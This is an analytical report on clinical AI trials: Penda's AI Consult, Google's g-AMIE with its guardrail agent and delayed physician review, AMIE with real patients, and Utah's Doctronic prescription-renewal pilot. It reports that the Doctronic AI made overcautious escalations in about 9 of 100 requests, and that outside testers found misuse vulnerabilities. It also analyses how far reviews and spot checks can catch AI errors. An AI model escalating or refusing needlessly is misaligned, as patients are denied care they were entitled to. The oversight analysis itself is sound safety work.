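Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) seen with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0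 percent) seen without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). WEMU reports this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The adjustment is reasonable, since the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401. But because the result changed direction after adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit.

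The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, an ambitious target for a tool that had reduced errors by about an eighth. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per thousand patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take a trial of about 139,000 people.

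The trial did support the earlier finding on quality. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Forcing clinicians to follow red alerts would therefore correct many mistakes, but would also impose about four pieces of bad advice per hundred alerts.

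Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial included no incentives for clinicians to follow the alerts, which may have weakened its effect. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult until the week before the trial and kept the habits they learned from it.

Both studies took place in one private network of urban clinics that had spent years on digital records and clinical audits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might benefit more because they have more errors to correct. That is plausible, but such clinics may also lack the staff to coach clinicians and adjust the alerts, and Korom and colleagues consider both tasks essential to the result.

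## AI that takes the history while a physician decides

In Penda's clinics, a clinician saw the patient and software checked the clinician's decisions. Google has tested the reverse, in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician later decides what to tell them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents this system, called g-AMIE, or "guardrailed" AMIE. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research chatbot for medical consultations. Earlier versions told patients what might be wrong with them, whereas g-AMIE may ask about symptoms but must not give individual medical advice.

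A consultation with g-AMIE therefore has two levels of autonomy. The system has full autonomy over the interview, because no clinician approves a question before the patient reads it, but only supervised autonomy over the diagnosis and treatment plan. The physician may review the case hours after the interview, but still does so before the patient receives the diagnosis and plan, unlike a check on a prescription that the patient already has.

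### Separating the interview from the advice

There are legal and practical reasons for having an AI take the history and a physician make the decisions. Diagnosing a patient or planning their treatment is a regulated activity, so a licensed professional has to approve the result before the patient hears it, as Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*. Supervising the AI live also takes up doctors' time. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes, so the number of conversations depends on how many doctors are on duty. With delayed review, a patient could describe their symptoms on Sunday evening and a physician could deal with the case on Monday morning.

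Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as a diagnosis or recommendation (such as a test, medicine, referral or lifestyle change) tailored to the patient. g-AMIE does work out possible diagnoses during the interview and uses them to choose its questions. It takes a general history, then asks questions that help distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. Finally, it summarises what the patient has reported, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

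Telling an LLM not to give advice is a weak safeguard, because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and the model is built to be helpful. A second LLM component, the guardrail agent, therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, making at most three attempts. Its instructions include the definition of advice and 11 labelled examples.

To test the guardrail agent, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. They agreed on only 80 percent of the labels, so the line between advice and ordinary conversation is blurred even for people. Measured against the two students who agreed most, the guardrail agent was right about 96 percent of turns. At 13 turns per conversation, the average in that set, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong classification in a conversation is

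1 − 0.96¹³ ≈ 0.41.

Many of these errors would be cases where the guardrail agent rewrote a harmless remark. The component that writes the replies also has instructions to avoid advice, so advice should appear in far fewer than 41 percent of conversations.

### What the reviewing physician sees

After the interview, a third component writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements such as temperature), assessment (possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician opens the transcript, note and message side by side in a "clinician cockpit", which Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The physician can edit both drafts, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

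In one simulated case, a 47-year-old woman had burning stomach pain after meals. g-AMIE asked about her diet, weight, medicines and family. When it asked whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. She also asked whether she might have cancer. g-AMIE said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that she would receive instructions by email.

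The AI's note named a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis and recommended an urgent endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach). The reviewing physician approved the message but added that the patient should go to hospital if the vomiting returned. This was sensible advice, but a real patient would not have received it until the email arrived. The definition of advice has no exception for emergencies, so the AI has to withhold even urgent advice, which can be dangerous.

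### Sixty simulated consultations

Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Half of the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently, and the other half involved conditions that it does not. Each actor played the same scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision.

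The 20 physicians in this comparison were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years of practice. The median was eight years for the ten nurse practitioners and six for the ten physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, all 40 were barred from giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases in the cockpit, and 19 more rated the interviews, notes and decisions. According to Stutz and Harris, the actors, reviewers and raters did not know who had conducted each interview, though g-AMIE's much longer notes may have revealed which interviews it had conducted.

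| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| "Red flag" symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Diagnoses improved by the reviewer's edits | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

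None of g-AMIE's interviews "definitely" contained advice. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log. Only one rater judged each interview, which is a weakness because three medical students had disagreed about a fifth of the labels. The physicians "definitely" gave advice in 15 percent of their interviews, but physicians normally discuss diagnoses during an interview, and nobody had trained this group to withhold advice.

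The red flags were ten symptoms per scenario that the examiners considered important to ask about. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not ask about all ten, so missing a third of them, as g-AMIE did, was not necessarily a mistake.

The raters generally preferred g-AMIE's notes, but the notes had flaws. In the paper, g-AMIE's fabrication rate was 12.5 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21 percent for the physicians. In one note, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. It also often left the objective section empty, although the actors could report readings such as their temperature.

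Treatment plans were weaker than diagnoses in all three groups. g-AMIE's plans included 38.5 percent of the next steps that the scenarios called for, while the clinicians' plans included 33 to 34 percent. Gemini, the model behind g-AMIE, scored both the plans and the top diagnoses, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans.

These results don't show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, caution that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because the clinicians were not used to the workflow or to consulting by text. Actors are also an imperfect substitute for patients, and 60 constructed scenarios do not represent everyday practice.

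### When review made the result worse

The reviewing physicians approved 93.3 percent of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent raters thought the physicians had made the right decision in only half of the cases. The raters mostly objected that the physicians had not edited the documents appropriately. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the approved advice is good.

The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. This is a case of human review adding more errors than it removes, although the raters scored quality on a scale rather than counting errors. When the same reviewers edited the clinicians' drafts, they improved the diagnoses in 10 scenarios for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and in 12 for the physicians.

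Part of this may be statistical, since a good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one. Reviewers also often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, which could lower a rating without changing the patient's care. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about the cases. None of the reviewers had been trained for the task, and some said in interviews that they wanted the cockpit to state whether the patient was in an emergency department or an ordinary clinic.

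Reviewers consistently corrected fabrications, and their edits improved the recommendations for follow-up, but they seldom improved on g-AMIE's diagnosis. They could easily check for fabrications because the transcript was next to the note, whereas checking a diagnosis required them to weigh the whole case again.

Reviewing a case took a physician about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study. If a full consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12. But reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in 6.7 percent of g-AMIE's cases. If each of these takes another 20 minutes, the average rises to 12 + 0.067 × 20 ≈ 13.3 minutes, and the saving falls to about a third. The saving might be smaller still compared with a spoken consultation, since talking is usually faster than typing. The seven reviewers interviewed after the study described editing the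 notes as mentally demanding.

### One hundred real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of using AMIE with real patients at a clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. This version of AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, which next steps to discuss with their clinician, so the study did not test g-AMIE's separation of interview from advice.

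One hundred adults with a new, non-emergency complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and had to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harm, the AI significantly distressed the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

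The supervising physicians did not stop any of the 100 chats. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, or one stop in every 33 or so chats. At that rate, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats would still be about 5 percent, since (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The supervisors also made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A review the next morning could also have corrected the mistake about the operation, but it might have come too late for the other two patients if either had been seriously ill.

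The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Since no participant needed emergency care, the study did not test whether AMIE can recognise an emergency and send the patient to hospital. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

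Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers established a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, with the diagnosis in the top three in 75 percent and first in 56 percent. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis and it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. In the 46 cases with a confirming test, accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

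Raters who did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had produced each diagnosis and plan found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's interview. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study can't show how AMIE changed patients' care, because it had no comparison group without AMIE.

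In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Patients in this study had already heard AMIE's suggestions by the time of the appointment. Under g-AMIE's rules, they would have to wait for advice until a clinician had read the case, which is safer for minor problems but worse for urgent ones.

In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health to compare Google's AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. Google seems committed to keeping physicians in charge. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) proposes "triadic care", in which AI agents help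 patients under the clinical authority of their physician.

### How far it resembles supervising a colleague

Physicians already take responsibility for patients they have not seen. Some American nurse practitioners work independently, some work under a written agreement that may include chart reviews, and others work under closer supervision. Vedadi and colleagues consider g-AMIE closest to working under a written agreement. In some settings, a physician must also co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. g-AMIE extends this rule to all individual advice.

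But a nurse practitioner who reports stomach pain has usually met the patient. They may have pressed on the abdomen and noticed that the patient looked pale, and the supervising physician can call them to ask how ill the patient seemed. g-AMIE has only what the patient typed, so the reviewer has no colleague's observations to rely on. The nurse practitioner can also lose their licence, whereas the physician who approves g-AMIE's advice is the only accountable professional.

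Supervisors also learn over months which colleagues need closer checking, but software can change overnight. Halfway through the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues replaced the model behind AMIE, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but a physician who had learned how the first model tended to behave would have had to learn this again for the second.

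The reviewing physician's greatest disadvantage is having to depend on the questions the AI chose to ask. A transcript lets the physician check whether the note matches the conversation, but it doesn't show what the patient would have said if asked something else. The woman with stomach pain mentioned the coffee-ground vomit only at the end, and g-AMIE had not asked about it. If she hadn't mentioned it, the physician would have read a long, orderly interview with no sign of bleeding.

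The raters in the simulated study thought that g-AMIE had gathered too little information in 6.7 percent of cases, although an appendix mentions just one such scenario. Either figure is reassuring, but the raters knew the correct diagnosis, so they could tell which questions mattered. A physician reviewing a real case has to suspect that something is missing before deciding to contact the patient.

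The reviewers who gave interviews wanted more ways to act, such as calling the patient, ordering tests or sending an ambulance. They also said they would always check certain red flag symptoms themselves. A hospital could have the software alert a physician as soon as a patient reports one of these symptoms. This would shorten the dangerous wait, but only if the patient mentions the symptom or the AI asks about it.

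## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

In the cases described so far, a clinician still made the final decision about treatment. Utah is testing whether software can decide alone whether to renew a patient's existing prescription. The test runs in a regulatory sandbox, in which a state suspends specific rules for a company for a limited time and under conditions.

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic, a telehealth company based in New York. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may authorize prescription renewals for Utah residents, which licensed professionals normally do.

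The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, though patients can still sue. The agreement also protects a Doctronic physician who is only the named prescriber on an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for clinicians in these pilots as "untouched".

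### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. On Doctronic's website, they read that they are dealing with generative AI, learn how to complain to the state, and create a free account. An outside company verifies their identity. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and name from the photo, and rejects the request if it can't match the name to the patient.

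Next, the software queries Surescripts, a network that holds patients' prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

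The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

Most of the clinical information comes from the patient. A critic in *Drug Topics* (2026) objects that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but the AI can't. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since their last blood test may feel well and answer every question truthfully without revealing the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that Surescripts does not reliably contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings or a doctor's note that the patient should stop a drug.

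### The drugs on the list

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the list contains no injectables or short courses of antibiotics. The memorandum says the list also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

This last claim is doubtful. The list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and mentions thyroid tests among the results that Surescripts lacks. It also proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

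For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the memorandum proposes asking patients about bleeding before each refill and referring anyone who answers "yes" to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, a physician would see the patient at about day 90, and current laboratory values would have to be on file. The software could never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

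The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. According to the FAQ, it has been removed, along with butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills. Barbiturates can cause dependence, so butalbital was an odd choice for a programme that promised drugs with low potential for abuse. The FAQ's list of changes to the Doctronic agreement omits the extra checks for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone.

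### Three phases of review

The agreement withdraws physician review in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Supervised autonomy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after release | Full autonomy |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Full autonomy |

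The state describes phase three as semi-autonomous because physicians still check a sample, but they do so only after release.

The office has since made phase one stricter. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. Under the old rule, the AI could have gained full autonomy over blood thinners after 250 requests that were mostly for blood pressure tablets.

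Phase one was still in force in May 2026, seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In late June, the American College of Physicians also described physician review as part of the current phase. The October version of the FAQ sets out the conditions for leaving phase one but does not report that any group has met them, so phase one is probably still in force. Early headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor therefore described what was planned for later. The agreement runs until October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

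The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with its AI but does not set a minimum rate. The office can therefore refuse to advance the pilot for any reason or advance it despite weak results.

### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 percent. A second physician then reviewed that 9 percent. Overall, at least one physician supported 97 percent of the AI's recommended renewals.

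Per hundred requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overcautious | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. Neither Fierce Healthcare, which calls the sample small, nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so the precision of the results is unknown. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, an observed agreement of 91 percent would be compatible with a true rate between 84 and 95 percent. With 1,000, the range would be 89 to 93 percent.

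The 97 percent figure is also biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the 91 percent of renewals that the first approved. When escalations are included, the first physician agreed with the AI's decision in about 85 percent of all requests (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

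The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, claims that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. A second review of disputed cases alone can't establish this. The result would be impressive if two physicians had independently judged a random set of requests.

A more basic problem is that these physicians, like those who reviewed g-AMIE's interviews, relied on the information the AI had gathered. High agreement therefore shows that the AI draws reasonable conclusions from its interview, but is much weaker evidence that the interview elicited the relevant information.

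The escalations are more encouraging, because an overcautious escalation takes some of the patient's time, while a careless renewal might cause a bleed. The office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the AI to approve more. That would help the nine patients per hundred who didn't need a physician, but the AI might also approve renewals for some of the 19 who did.

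After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analysis rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. These results are reassuring about the AI working with a physician, since a physician had to approve every renewal. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

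### The company's 500 earlier cases

Doctronic also cites a much higher rate of agreement from a different task. Its proposal to the state describes a company study of 500 urgent care telehealth visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

The treatments matched more often than the diagnoses, almost a fifth of which differed, possibly because many urgent care complaints lead to the same advice. For example, a doctor who diagnoses a cold and one who diagnoses a viral sore throat will both recommend rest and painkillers. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the AI's in 36.1 percent of cases (about 34 of 95).

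The study has little bearing on renewals. An urgent care visit usually concerns a new complaint that the clinician has to diagnose. In a renewal, the diagnosis is already known, and the danger is that something has changed since the drug was last prescribed. An AI could be excellent at diagnosing new complaints and still miss slow kidney damage when renewing a prescription.

### What 250 clean reviews can prove

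Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. As with the 100 AMIE chats that no supervisor stopped, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.012.

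With 95 percent confidence, a clean record therefore rules out only rates of serious error above about 1.2 percent. At 1.2 percent, 1,000 renewals would include 12 serious errors. The 1.2 percent limit comes from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event. By the same rule, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews without a serious error.

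The rule also shows why the change to separate medication groups matters. If only six of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners, finding no serious errors in those six would have been compatible with a serious error in almost 40 percent of blood thinner renewals. If physicians review 250 blood thinner prescriptions and find no serious errors, that limit falls to 1.2 percent. The drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moved on.

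This calculation assumes that the physicians recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 reviews are as informative as 125 perfect ones, and the limit doubles to 2.4 percent. If they miss two thirds, as the physicians did in Biro's study of message drafts, the limit rises to 3.6 percent. Errors caused by missing records are even harder to notice, and more reviews will not reveal them if the reviewer lacks the same records.

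The limit applies only to the software and patients that physicians reviewed. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more requests after phase one, the 250 reviews will not cover the new version.

### What a spot check can catch

In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals after release. If a month's renewals contain *k* serious errors, a random 10 percent sample misses each of them with probability 0.9. The chance that it includes at least one is

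1 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Serious errors that month | Chance that a 5% sample includes at least one | Chance that a 10% sample does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 22 | 68% | 90% |
| 29 | 77% | 95% |

Physicians who review a 10 percent sample but overlook half of the errors do no better than perfect reviewers with a 5 percent sample.

If 12 of 1,000 renewals in a month contained serious errors, a rate that phase one could not rule out even if it found none, a 10 percent sample would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them but would include only 1.2 on average. The rest would be caught only if a pharmacist became suspicious or the patient noticed the problem. Some of these patients would already have a 90-day supply at home.

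Spot checks are therefore a reasonable way to notice when a system gets much worse, such as after a faulty update that affects dozens of patients, but they are a poor defence against a rare, lethal mistake. Physician review of every case in phase two would find far more errors, though still only after release.

### The dispute over the pilot

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that without this, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

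The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. The vetting answers the charge that no doctors saw the plan, but the response doesn't explain why the board wasn't included. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

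The reply defends phase one, but the board's main worry is about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians (2026) made this distinction in a letter of 25 June, accepting that physicians were reviewing renewals for now but opposing any move to autonomous renewal without independent evidence of safety. The college considers agreement rates insufficient and wants to know whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly refuses refills or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned that reviewers may develop automation bias. These demands are compatible with the state's decision to continue phase one.

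The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension in May. It feared that physicians under pressure would rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations, and asked for records of when they override it. It also argued that the AI office should defer to the board because the office is not a medical licensing authority. This argument is weaker, because the state's licensing division also signed the agreement and the board only advises that division.

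Doctronic's proposal treats prescription renewals as repetitive administrative work, but its critics consider them clinical decisions. According to Public Citizen, *Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program* (Gerke et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2026) argues that licensed professionals are better suited than software to monitor treatment, adjust doses and reassess patients. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at renewal, when a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it.

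Defenders reply that many human renewals involve no such judgement. According to the memorandum, clinicians covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, either a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

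AI renewals should be compared with usual care, because a patient who doesn't use Doctronic gets an ordinary renewal or none. But the memorandum describes its own examples as imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past records also matter most in chronic illness. Supporting Oskowitz's claim, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor" would require a trial that compares serious errors in AI renewals with those in ordinary ones.

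The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's electronic record or arrange a free telehealth visit before renewing any prescription. It instead recommended that Doctronic be required to offer both, but that patients be allowed to decline and give a reason. The stricter rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

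That is a serious argument. The office also argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, but this is weak because the same memorandum calls for laboratory values on file for several drugs on the list. A compromise would be to require records only for those drugs.

Information doesn't flow reliably in the other direction either. A patient's own doctor gets no alert when Doctronic renews a prescription, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company sends the data to Surescripts and leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. If a doctor expects a patient to return for a check-up when their tablets run out, a renewal may delay that visit without the doctor knowing why.

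**Missed doses.** A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The memorandum cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs each year. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Applied to deaths, that would be 37,500 a year nationally and roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1 percent of the country's population.

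Even if these estimates are right, the pilot could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle's 30 percent includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a $4 renewal doesn't make the medicine cheaper. People who forget their tablets or dislike the side effects won't benefit either. Still, the argument shows that delay harms patients, so a system that escalated everything would also do harm. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box*, which found the May results "very reasonable", quotes the founders' larger hope that consultations costing a few dollars today will soon cost pennies.

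Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, examined the contract in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026). According to TechTarget, she found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries. According to the memorandum, the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now states in its FAQ that companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, though courts have yet to settle who is liable when such software makes a mistake.

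Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received. The agreement makes this possible, because the office's director can approve amendments in writing after consulting the licensing division. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectables such as GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes, once the system has proved safe. So far, however, the amendments have removed drugs and lengthened phase one.

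### A medical device or the practice of medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that treats disease, while the states license the people who practise medicine. An AI that renews prescriptions could come under either federal or state authority. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, described such products as "devices — maybe you could call them devices — that are purporting to practice medicine", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

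The argument for calling the software a device is that it performs treatment itself. Public Citizen cites Mello, as well as Gerke and colleagues, for the view that autonomous prescribing systems are probably devices, particularly when they do more than support a clinician's judgement. This argument is much stronger in the later phases, when the software decides on renewals, than in phase one, when a physician decides on each one.

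The case for calling AI refills medical practice rests on the physician's role. According to the FAQ, a licensed physician signs every refill, either directly or through a protocol physicians set for the AI. Doctors already use standing orders, which let nurses give certain vaccines without asking a doctor each time. But a nurse has a licence and can depart from the protocol when a patient looks ill. In phase three, the named physician might never know about a particular patient.

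In January 2026, the FDA declined to take a position and said the matter fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or step in later. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

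The Associated Press also reported that state and federal law technically bar AI from handling prescriptions and that Utah waived those requirements. But a state can waive only its own rules. The agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs, so it would not protect the company if the FDA changed its position.

Whether the software counts as a device or as medical practice determines who sees the evidence first. If it is a device, the company may have to satisfy the FDA before selling it anywhere in the country. If it is medical practice, each state can set its own standard, and Doctronic has already held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. In slides for the medical board, Utah suggests combining the two, with the FDA evaluating an AI's training and the state then monitoring it through a "digital residency".

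### Utah's other pilots

Utah has set clearer standards for other companies. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as SSRI antidepressants, but not controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescriptions are released, and on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The AI must hand over to a clinician any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

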